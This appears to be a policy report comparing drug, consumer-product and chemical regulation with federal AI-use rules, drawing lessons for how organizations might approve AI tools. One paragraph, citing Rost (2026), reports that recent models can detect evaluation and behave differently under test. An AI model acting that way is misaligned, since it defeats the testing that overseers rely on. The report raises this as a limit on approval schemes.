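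The manufacturer's trials could have given the earlier warning without medical records. Across all its placebo-controlled trials combined, the risk of death or blood-clot events such as heart attacks was already 35% higher with rofecoxib by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. No single trial was large enough to be convincing.

When a 74-year-old with arthritis had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller. A caseworker who reads a single summary from the biased model Rickman tested likewise has little reason to object to it.

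### The cost of waiting, and of hurrying

Strict review also delays good drugs and discourages companies from developing some of them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year without much reducing the share that were ineffective, and that patients therefore lost more than they gained. Critics pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in other countries, so the law could not explain the whole decline. They also objected that Peltzman had judged effectiveness largely from sales, which depend on doctors' beliefs about a drug and are not a direct measure of whether it works.

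The FDA's accelerated approval program gives a more direct measure of delay. Since 1992 it has let the agency approve drugs for serious illnesses that lack good treatments based on an early sign, such as a fall in virus levels. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 uses outside cancer and found that the program brought drugs to patients about 4.5 years sooner. But one in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the agency took more than 11 years to withdraw approval for one use that lacked evidence that the drug worked.

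*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers cancer drugs too. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 50% of accelerated approvals to ordinary ones, and 12% had been withdrawn. Among approvals granted before 2012, withdrawal took a median of about ten years. At those rates, 100 accelerated approvals would give patients 225 drug-years of earlier access to confirmed drugs (50 drugs, each 4.5 years early) and leave drugs that are later withdrawn on sale for 120 drug-years (12 drugs, ten years each). The other 38 would still be undecided. This estimate is crude, because the 4.5 years comes only from uses outside cancer and a year of a drug that works is worth more to some patients than to others. But it shows how much the balance depends on ending failed approvals promptly.

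Deadlines for reviewers can also shorten the wait. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of review, and the FDA has promised decisions by target dates. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter corrected some of them. According to the revised figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others.

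Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change them noticeably. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and carry more risk, regardless of the deadline. Yet Downing and colleagues, studying different years, found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved close to a deadline. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, which fits the idea that easy cases are reviewed quickly and turn out to be safer.

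Calendar dates provide a better test, since a drug's own risks don't depend on the date. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that these drugs are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. They attribute the pattern to regulators trying to finish pending work. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they suggest spreading approvals more evenly or holding some drugs from busy periods for further review. An AI approval office with a target date for replies could likewise mark the approvals it rushed and recheck those tools first.

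### Would an FDA for AI work?

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms", a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and approve the most dangerous before sale. Later proposals concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* sets out the approval steps in detail and takes most of them from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

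Under this scheme, a company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow during training, and show that it had security measures. During training, the regulator would list requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After the experiments, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for release. Controls would start before training because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the company could use it internally, whereas an unsold drug in a laboratory endangers few people.

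*Certified Safe* supports this approach with aviation's record of two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, at more than ten million flights a year. Certification explains only part of that record, which also depends on trained pilots, air traffic control and the investigation of every accident. AI has no close equivalent of those investigations. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges serious difficulties, including how to write a complete list of requirements for a general-purpose model and how to design an experiment that reliably shows that the model meets each one.

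Daniel Carpenter, whose deadline study appears above, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that approval fits frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance for a named disease, but developers keep altering an AI model and other firms build on it, so it is hard to say what the product is. Researchers know roughly which harms to look for in a drug, but they may be unable to list the harms of frontier AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. Frontier AI can also harm people other than its users. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might remove some of these obstacles.

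*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior, and that access to a model's internal data does not solve this. Drug trials do not have this problem, because a pill has the same chemistry inside a trial as outside it. If a model behaves better under test, the 3/n formula fails because the clean cases do not reflect the behavior users will meet.

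Most of these objections matter less for an agency that wants a tool to summarize files. The agency can name the product, the task and the main errors, and can test the tool on its ordinary records, which look the same as the files the tool will summarize. The objections matter more for an AI agent with access to the agency's email and finance systems, because the approver cannot list in advance what the agent might do.

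### AI devices that the FDA already reviews

The FDA has long reviewed medical devices that use AI. It had authorized more than 1,250 of them by early 2025, 76% in radiology, according to Rost. None used generative AI, which writes text or creates images on request.

Most of these devices went through nothing like a drug trial. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt et al., 2026), which FDA staff wrote in a personal capacity, explains that the agency places devices in three classes by risk. Most imaging devices fall in the middle class. Their makers must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning as safe and effective for the stated purpose. Many devices have a very general purpose, such as producing images of the whole body, and reach the market on the basis of laboratory tests and sample images. The FDA generally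 does not see how well such a device performs on a particular task, such as finding a small tumor, and hospitals should not assume that anyone has tested it for that task.

Delfino and colleagues cite a study in which three radiologists looked for liver tumors on standard-dose scans and on lower-dose scans improved with AI. They rated the AI images slightly higher for quality, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but detected only 136 of 161 tumors on them, compared with 159 on the standard images. The study changed the dose and the software together, so the AI may not account for all 23 extra misses. But an approver relying on the ratings would have chosen the images on which radiologists missed more tumors. An agency makes the same mistake if it asks caseworkers whether they like a chatbot's summaries but never checks whether the summaries contain the information a decision requires.

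Until recently, a company that wanted to retrain its AI model on new data usually had to seek approval again, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024). The cost of a new approval gave makers a reason to leave an aging model alone, even though scanners and patients change and a model trained on older images becomes less reliable. Only 2% of AI devices that the FDA had cleared reported an update with new data, though many were only a few years old and may not have needed one. Europe also had too few approvers. In July 2023, only seven of 35 approved inspection bodies offered an audit within a year.

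In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on a compromise that lets a company submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan describes which changes the company expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and how it will monitor the results. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. A change that adds a risk or alters the intended use still needs a new review.

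González and colleagues point out that the rules do not define when performance has improved or worsened. They want companies to settle that before approval by choosing the measures, keeping separate test cases, and deciding what happens if an update helps some patients and harms others.

Such a plan would suit an organization whose supplier keeps replacing the model behind an approved product. The agency could keep 500 old files with a correct summary of each, run every new version on them, and set in advance the error rate at which it would switch the feature off. It would need the supplier to announce changes and, preferably, to keep the old version available for a while. Few small customers could get those terms on their own, though a government that buys for many agencies might.

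### Licensing a product for a country and approving a tool at work

Much of this evidence concerns national regulators, which decide what a whole country may buy. If the FDA wrongly refuses a drug, every American patient goes without it. If one agency wrongly refuses a chatbot, others can still try it, and the first agency can learn from their results and reverse its decision. A mistaken refusal by an organization therefore does less harm than one by a regulator, provided that somebody reconsiders it.

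The state can make a drug company run trials and then inspect the records, while an organization usually has to accept what a vendor will show it. But the organization has the files on which it will use the tool. A vendor's test on other people's documents is little guide to how the tool handles a benefits claim with three changes of address, and the organization can find out by spending a few weeks testing the tool on old claims.

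Organizations could also find harms after approval much more easily than drug regulators do. The FDA depends on doctors choosing to report problems, and it often does not know how many people took a drug. An employer can log every use of an approved tool, so it knows the total and can draw a random sample. If it checked 100 summaries a month for a year and found no serious errors, the highest plausible rate of serious errors would fall from the pilot's 1% to about 0.25%, as long as the model stayed the same. Drug regulators would need a complete national set of medical records to do anything similar.

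Drug approval has a further safeguard that most AI approvals lack. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and a doctor then decides whether it suits each patient. An employer that approves a chatbot usually gives it to all staff at once, for any task. The employer can restore some of that second check by approving the chatbot only for specific uses, such as summarizing medical evidence for a caseworker who also reads the original documents.

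## Consumer products and chemicals: what control after sale catches and misses

American companies can sell most consumer products, such as ladders, toasters and cribs, without a regulator's approval, whereas new drugs need FDA approval first. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) acts if evidence of harm emerges after a product goes on sale. This is post-market control, the regulatory equivalent of a default-permit rule. For decades, American law treated most chemicals in much the same way.

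### How the commission learns about a hazard

The commission is small for its task. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that the agency had 539 staff and oversaw products on which Americans spend $1.6 trillion, or about $3 billion per employee.

Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if they learn that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or carries an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that reports its own product may have to recall it, so it has a reason to decide that the evidence isn't strong enough yet. The commission therefore also uses consumers' complaints and NEISS, a system through which hospital emergency departments voluntarily share records of injuries involving consumer products, without names, birthdates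 or addresses.

Like voluntary reports about drugs, these records mostly reveal harms that a doctor can connect with a product, such as a hand cut by a lawnmower. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), the commission began pressing large hospital systems in 2026 for identifiable records of every emergency patient. The office objects that this goes far beyond consumer products. An employer that logs every chatbot conversation to look for errors faces a similar tradeoff between detection and privacy.

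If a mandatory standard covers the product, the commission's staff have to show that the product breaks it. If none does, they have to collect evidence of a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury, and then negotiate a remedy with the company. GAO notes that cases without a standard are generally more complex. The law also limits the commission's power to write mandatory standards where a voluntary industry standard would be enough. A benefits agency has the same difficulty when no written rule covers a problem with AI. A manager can quickly stop a team that breaks a rule against entering claimants' names in a chatbot, but one who suspects that the chatbot's summaries are poor has to gather evidence first.

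### Why recalled products stay in people's homes

Most recalls are voluntary. The commission coordinated 259 of them in the 2019 fiscal year, covering about 20 million units. It judges them by the correction rate, the share of recalled units that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases.

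That figure includes units still in warehouses and shops. The rate for products already in consumers' hands was below 10%, according to *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017), an account by Kids In Danger, a safety charity that attended the workshop. If the 65% is a share of all units and sellers corrected every unit they still held, about six in ten recalled units had never reached a customer. Recalls therefore work mainly by stopping further sales, so they are less effective the later they come.

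The true rate for consumers could be lower, because recalls with poor returns stay open longer and so drop out of the data, as Kids In Danger points out. It could also be higher. CPSC told Congress that the rate probably understates success, since some people may keep using a product more carefully and others throw a cheap one away without asking for a refund. In the 32 recalls CPSC studied for Congress, about a quarter of the consumers thought to be using the product contacted the company. Recalls do best when the seller has a list of buyers and can write to each of them.

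An employer has a list of users for any AI tool it provides, and can usually close every account at once. It has no such list for tools that staff use through personal accounts, so withdrawing those is more like recalling a second-hand crib, whose current owner the manufacturer may not know.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of Mattel, sold 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers between 2009 and 2019. The sleeper held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, although pediatricians had long advised that babies sleep flat. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff report based on company documents and interviews, shows who knew about the danger at each point.

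| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 to February 2009 | Fisher-Price's safety committee warned three times that the company needed research on the baby's position | The company |
| October 2009 | Sales began | The company |
| 2010 and 2011 | Australia's regulator warned the company privately, and Canada stopped it from selling the product as a sleeper | The company and foreign regulators |
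| December 2012 | The company received a report of a baby who had died in the sleeper in September 2011 | The company; the commission also knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012 |
| February 2018 | The commission asked for a full report, and its staff counted 17 deaths | The company and the commission |
| May 2018 | The commission warned parents about inclined sleepers without naming the product or its maker | The public, in part |
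| April 2019 | The magazine *Consumer Reports* was about to publish a count of at least 29 deaths, and the company recalled the product | Everyone |

About seven and a half years passed between the first reported death and the recall. For the last 14 months of that period, the regulator was worried but the public did not know which product was involved.

Fisher-Price did not have to show anyone that sleeping at an angle was safe. It consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician, and observed 62 babies in the Rock 'n Play. In 2010 the commission proposed limiting the incline of infant sleep products to five degrees, which would have excluded the Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price objected, and the commission left inclined sleepers out of the new rule. A private standards body then wrote a voluntary standard for them through a committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer. The standard set the maximum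 at 30 degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play. When a pediatrician wrote to the company in 2013 to say that parents were using the product unsafely, it replied that the sleeper met all applicable standards.

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act kept the commission quiet. Before the commission can publish information that identifies a manufacturer, it must generally let the manufacturer comment, and the manufacturer can sue to stop publication. Early in 2019 the commission answered a data request from *Consumer Reports* and accidentally left in the names of products and companies. The magazine refused the commission's request to destroy the data. Reporters asked the commission for comment on 1 April. Fisher-Price offered a recall on 4 April, and the commission announced it on 12 April. The committee's staff concluded that neither the company nor the commission had been planning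 a recall before the reporters asked for comment.

Fisher-Price denied that its product was to blame, telling the commission that many of the deaths involved loose bedding or babies who had rolled over. Its consultants calculated that the risk of death was lower in its product than in cribs. The commission rejected the comparison because families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand, so sales figures understate how many babies sleep in them. Without a reliable count of users, neither side could settle the question from deaths alone.

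An ordinary trial before launch could not have settled it either. By January 2023, about 100 deaths had reportedly occurred in the sleepers, or roughly one for every 47,000 units, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers*. By the 3/n formula that drug companies use, a trial would need about 140,000 babies to rule out a risk that small.

A much smaller study found the danger by measuring babies' muscle activity and oxygen levels on flat and inclined surfaces. The commission hired the biomechanics researcher Erin Mannen to lead it after rejecting Fisher-Price's analysis. Her team found that a baby who rolled onto its stomach in an inclined product would tire faster and could suffocate. The study cost $248,000, less than three days of the product's worldwide sales in 2017. Fisher-Price could have paid for such a study in 2009. An agency worried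 about a rare, serious AI error can likewise test for the conditions that produce it, without waiting for enough wrong decisions to count. For example, it can give the tool files in which two people share a surname.

Almost three years after the recall, Fisher-Price had accounted for fewer than 10% of the Rock 'n Play sleepers, according to Kids In Danger's *Eight More Infant Deaths Spur Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play Recall Re-Announcement* (2023). In a 2020 survey of childcare centers in three states, one in ten that cared for babies said they still used inclined sleepers. At least eight babies died in a Rock 'n Play after the recall.

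### Testing children's products before sale

In 2008, after companies recalled millions of toys containing too much lead, Congress moved children's products closer to prior approval. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act requires makers to have an independent laboratory test children's products against the applicable safety rules before sale. It also lets the commission turn voluntary standards for cribs and other infant products into mandatory ones.

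The Rock 'n Play went on sale the year after this law passed. The mandatory standard for bassinets didn't mention the angle of the bed, so a laboratory could have tested the sleeper against every rule without finding the problem. A security questionnaire for AI tools fails in the same way when none of its questions cover the hazard.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory standards help. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that crib deaths fell by nearly 80% from 1973 to 2019 and partly credits a mandatory crib standard from 2011. But that standard existed for only the last eight of those 46 years, so most of the fall may have had other causes. Testing can also fail through fraud. In May 2026 the commission began a campaign against counterfeit safety labels and certification marks, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026).

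Congress eventually banned inclined sleepers, effective November 2022. The House committee's staff proposed a more general rule. If an infant product fell outside every existing standard, the commission would have to accept evidence that it was safe before a company could sell it. Familiar products would keep their present rule. An organization could do the same with AI by letting staff use new tools for tasks the organization has already assessed and requiring approval for new kinds of task.

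### The commission in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). An appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, and a federal judge closed the case on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). From August 2025 the commission had too few members to make formal decisions. Its last two members had voted to give the chairman nearly all of its powers, and no court had ruled on whether that was legal, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. Two new members restored the quorum on 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026).

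Product Safety Letter's *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026) counts a record 422 recalls in 2025 and estimates that there would have been 541 if every company the commission warned the public about had agreed to one. So in roughly one case in five, the commission warned the public but did not get a recall. These one-sided warnings rose by more than 700% over the four years to 2025, according to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026).

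These counts don't show whether consumers are safer. Recalls could rise because the commission is working harder or acting on weaker evidence, or because more dangerous products are arriving. The counts also leave out the time between first injury and recall and the share of products that come back. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* says former staff fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, and one budget request would have closed it and given its work to the health department.

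The commission's plan for 2026 puts enforcement ahead of writing new rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan and Commission Nominee* (2026). This may catch more bad products now, but cases will still take longer to prove when no mandatory standard covers the product.

### Chemicals that were already in use

President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, five years after White House advisers proposed a law to find and control dangerous chemicals (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed the more than 60,000 chemicals already in commerce, and companies could keep making all of them. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a chemical that was not on the list, and could start if the EPA did not object in time. Like the drug law before 1962, this requirement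 was a default-permit rule with a waiting period.

To restrict an old chemical, the EPA had to prove that it posed an "unreasonable risk" after weighing costs and benefits. Even ordering a company to test one was hard, because the EPA first needed data showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it.

The EPA was slow to test and restrict old chemicals. By 1990 it had complete test data for only six and had not finished assessing those, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). GAO found that by 1994 the agency had reviewed the risks of about 2% of the old chemicals. In 2006 GAO reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when reviews began in 1979. Companies voluntarily agreed to provide data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities, but left out more than 200 others.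 By 2009 the EPA had restricted five old chemicals.

The EPA acted on new chemicals more often, though its check was shallow. GAO reported in 2005 that companies did not have to test new chemicals and usually didn't, so the EPA predicted toxicity by comparing each one with chemicals of similar structure. Even so, it took some action to reduce the risk of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, or 11%, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 old ones. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the EPA could limit a new chemical by agreement with the company but needed a formal rule for an old one. But that difference is itself a benefit of checking early, because a company waiting for permission will accept conditions that it would fight in court once it had built a factory. Similarly, a team that wants a chatbot will probably agree more readily to keep names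 out of it before the pilot than after a year of use.

Asbestos shows how hard it could be to remove an old chemical. Doctors knew that it caused lung cancer long before 1976. After a decade of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out nearly all products that contained it. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule because the EPA had not supported it with substantial evidence or shown that a milder measure would not be enough. The court left in place a ban on new uses of asbestos, but most existing uses stayed legal. GAO noted that the European Union and several other countries had largely banned asbestos by 2009. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last form that American companies still imported, until March 2024, and it gave some factories years to comply.

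### PFOA, from company laboratory to public limit

DuPont used the chemical PFOA from 1951 to make the nonstick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA lasts for years in the human body and does not break down in the environment. The EPA added it to its list without a safety review because it was already in use in 1976.

DuPont's researchers found in 1961 that PFOA enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981 the manufacturer 3M told DuPont that the chemical had caused eye defects in the offspring of rats. DuPont then checked the babies of seven women who worked with Teflon and found that two had eye defects. In 1984 it found PFOA in the tap water of nearby towns. It told neither the public nor the EPA, although the 1976 act requires companies to report evidence of substantial risk.

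Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, brought the problem to light when he called a lawyer, Robert Bilott, in 1998. Bilott's lawsuit forced DuPont to hand over its files, and he sent the evidence to the EPA in 2001. DuPont paid $16.5 million in 2005 to settle the EPA's claim that it had withheld information. In 2006, eight companies agreed to stop using PFOA by 2015. Scientists appointed under a legal settlement studied about 69,000 local people and by 2012 had linked the chemical to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The EPA set a binding limit for PFOA in drinking water in April 2024, forty years after DuPont found it in tap water. In 2025 the EPA said it would keep the limit but intended to give water companies until 2031 to meet it.

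The regulator took 40 years to detect the problem, but the company detected it much sooner. No doctor in West Virginia could have traced one patient's kidney cancer to the water, and the only people with the relevant measurements had a financial reason to keep them secret. An AI supplier is in a similar position because it sees errors across all its customers, while each customer sees only its own. A contract requiring the supplier to report known faults would shorten the delay if the supplier complied.

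Both laws also protected companies' secrets. The EPA could not publish much of the information it received because companies claimed it was confidential. The agency has not routinely challenged these claims, so nobody knows how many were justified, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*.

### Two attempts to reverse the burden of proof

Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. The EPA must now make a formal finding about the risk of each new chemical before a company may manufacture it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because the EPA hasn't objected. The EPA must also evaluate old chemicals in batches, with deadlines, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. The 2024 asbestos ban was the first rule to result from one of these evaluations.

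Requiring a decision creates a queue if there are too few people to make it. The EPA completed only one of its first ten evaluations of old chemicals on time, and from 2017 to 2022 it typically finished fewer than 10% of new-chemical reviews within 90 days. In 2023 GAO warned that the agency would probably keep struggling to recruit and retain the staff it needed to meet its deadlines. The shortage of reviewers, which left chemicals unexamined before 2016, now causes delays, some of which may keep a safer substitute off the market.

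The European Union changed the rule more thoroughly with a regulation called REACH, which took effect in 2007 and applies the principle "no data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data. Companies also had to register chemicals already on the market, in three waves that ended in 2018, starting with the largest quantities and the most hazardous substances. They had registered more than 20,000 chemicals by the last deadline.

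In about a decade, Europe therefore obtained files on far more chemicals than the United States had ordered tests for in almost three decades. But many of the files rely on predictions from similar chemicals, and official checks have often found required information missing. Regulators originally had to check only 5% of the files, and the EU later raised the minimum to 20%. Once a company has filed its data, it may sell the chemical without waiting for approval, and the authorities must still show a risk before restricting it. REACH is best understood as default-deny until a company files its data and default-permit afterward.

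That combination suits moderate-risk AI tools. An office could refuse any tool until the team had submitted a completed test on its own files, then allow it without a further decision. As the missing data show, someone would have to read a fair sample of the tests.

### How often precaution turns out to be unnecessary

Regulators acted too late on asbestos and PFOA. Critics of precaution worry about the opposite error, restricting something harmless. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a search for examples of this error, and *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) describes the results at greater length.

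They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, otherwise on national reviews, and on individual studies if there were neither.

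Four of the 88 cases met the definition:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976, when a vaccination campaign against an epidemic that never came caused some deaths
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

About a third of the other cases were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still uncertain. Some alarms, such as the claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, had led to no regulation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions.

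Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria were biased toward finding real risks. For example, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causal. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up.

With about 29 real risks and four false alarms, false alarms make up 12% of the settled cases. A third of all the cases are undecided. If half of these proved harmless and regulators had acted on them, the share of false alarms would rise to about 30%. The share among all precautionary rules is probably lower, because the list consists of cases that critics had picked out as mistakes.

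The count also leaves out two harms of precaution. One is excessive regulation of risks that are real but small. Fraiberg and Trebilcock's *Risk Regulation* reviews evidence that the cost per life saved differs dramatically between safety rules, which implies that some of the money would save more lives elsewhere. The other is the loss of useful products that never appeared because their makers expected a refusal. Nobody writes case studies of these products, so a review of alleged false alarms cannot include them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that regulators seldom ban something completely harmless, but it is little help in estimating how much useful work a default-deny rule prevents. Refusing a chatbot usually causes a loss that the count omits, because the chatbot carries some small risk and would have saved some time.

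### Exemptions that turn one rule into the other

A default-deny rule with a large enough exemption works as default-permit. The 1976 chemicals law exempted every chemical already on sale. Europe had a similar exemption before REACH. Firms had to test a new chemical if they sold more than 10 kilograms of it a year, but did not have to test the roughly 100,000 chemicals that were on sale before late 1981. The exemption gave companies a reason to stay with old, untested chemicals, because a safer replacement would have to pass a review that the old one had not.

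Organizations create the same incentive when they require approval for new AI tools but not existing ones. A team can keep using a doubtful chatbot it has had since 2023, while a colleague who finds a better one has to fill in a form. Staged deadlines like the EU's could fix this. A benefits agency could require evidence within a month for every tool that touches claimants' files, within six months for tools that draft letters, and within a year for the rest, and switch off any tool that misses its deadline. It would first need an inventory of its tools, as the EPA did for chemicals.

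Under American food law, a company has needed the FDA's approval since 1958 to add a new substance to food, unless qualified experts generally recognize the substance as safe. Congress had ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind, but a company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. In 2013 Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 such decisions that companies had voluntarily reported to the FDA over 15 years. In every case the decision maker was an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consultant it had hired, or a panel that one of the two had selected.

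In 2022 nearly 400 Americans reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and its maker, Daily Harvest, blamed an ingredient called tara flour. In 2024 the FDA said that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption that lets companies use ingredients "generally recognized as safe" without the agency's approval. Customers noticed the illness within weeks because it was sudden and severe. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of heart disease could enter food under the same exemption and stay there for decades. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies.

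An AI policy has an equivalent exemption if it requires approval only for "high-risk" uses and lets each team classify its own. The people who want the tool then decide whether it needs approval. A central office can limit the damage by requiring teams to record each decision and by checking a random sample.

### Four kinds of product compared

| | Who must prove what | What is known at entry | Who usually notices harm first | Typical detection lag | Ease of reversal |
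|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drugs** | The company must prove safety and effectiveness | Results from trials on up to about 3,000 people | Doctors and patients | A median of 4.2 years to the first safety action, where there is one | Labels change fairly easily; withdrawals are rare |
| **Consumer products** | The commission must prove a hazard, unless the product breaks a mandatory standard | Whatever the company chose to test, plus laboratory results for children's products | Injured people and their families, and then the company | Short for obvious injuries; over seven years for the Rock 'n Play | Sales can stop in days, but few sold units come back |
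| **Old chemicals** | In the US, the EPA must prove unreasonable risk; in the EU, the company must first supply data | In the US, often very little | Company scientists, exposed workers and neighbors | Decades | Hard, because industries depend on them and some remain in water and bodies |
| **New chemicals** | The company must notify the EPA, which since 2016 must make a finding | Mostly predictions from similar chemicals | An EPA reviewer, if anyone | Unknown; probably years for slow harms | Easy before production, harder afterwards |

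AI adoption inside an organization does not fit one row, because it can cause different kinds of harm. An invented fact in a decision letter most resembles a defective consumer product. The claimant can often see the error, but complaints reach the agency one at a time, and somebody has to connect them. The agency can stop the tool faster than Fisher-Price could stop sales, but that does not correct the letters already sent, just as ending sales did not remove the sleepers already in people's homes. The agency should record which cases involved the tool so that it can write to each claimant directly.

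The risk of a data leak is most like the risk from a new chemical, because the approver can judge most of it before use and set conditions while the team still wants approval. Once files have leaked, the agency can't be sure of getting them back, just as no one can take PFOA out of a river.

Slow bias and the gradual loss of skill among caseworkers who no longer read whole files both resemble old chemicals, because use spreads before anyone has measured the effects. Unlike the EPA in 1976, the agency owns the files and can run a comparison without first proving that a risk exists. It should assume that nobody has yet run one for any tool that was in use before the rules arrived.

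When an organization wrongly refuses an AI use, the lost work is like the benefit lost when a regulator wrongly refuses a drug, except that caseworkers are less likely than patients and drug companies to know what they are missing.

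## Governments' rules for their own use of AI

The US federal government publishes its rules for how agencies use AI and an annual list of those uses, so outsiders can compare what the rules required with what agencies did.

The main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, March 2024), issued under President Biden, required agencies to put safeguards around any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using AI that still lacked them on 1 December 2024. Under President Trump, OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Agencies must now "remove barriers to innovation" but must also apply minimum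 practices to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Neither memo covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards.

### The two memos clause by clause

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with extra duties for the second | One category, high-impact AI |
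| Who may exempt a use on the official list | Only the agency's chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, if OMB agreed | None mentioned |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would raise overall risk or block critical operations | The same |
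| Pilots | Safeguards apply to any real-world use | Exempt if limited in scale and time and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Checks before use | Real-world test, impact assessment, independent evaluation | Test, impact assessment, independent reviewer inside the agency |
| Checks during use | Monitoring, plus human review and new tests at least once a year | Monitoring and periodic human review, where feasible |
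| Differences between groups | Agency must test for them and reduce harmful ones | Monitoring must look for effects that may break civil rights law |
| People affected | Notice of an adverse decision, an appeal, and a way to opt out where practicable | Human review and an appeal, when appropriate |
| AI without the safeguards | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |

Both memos combine the two defaults. Neither memo requires approval for an ordinary use, such as a chatbot that drafts internal emails, although an agency's separate security checks still apply. A high-impact use may start only after the agency has tested it and assessed its impact.

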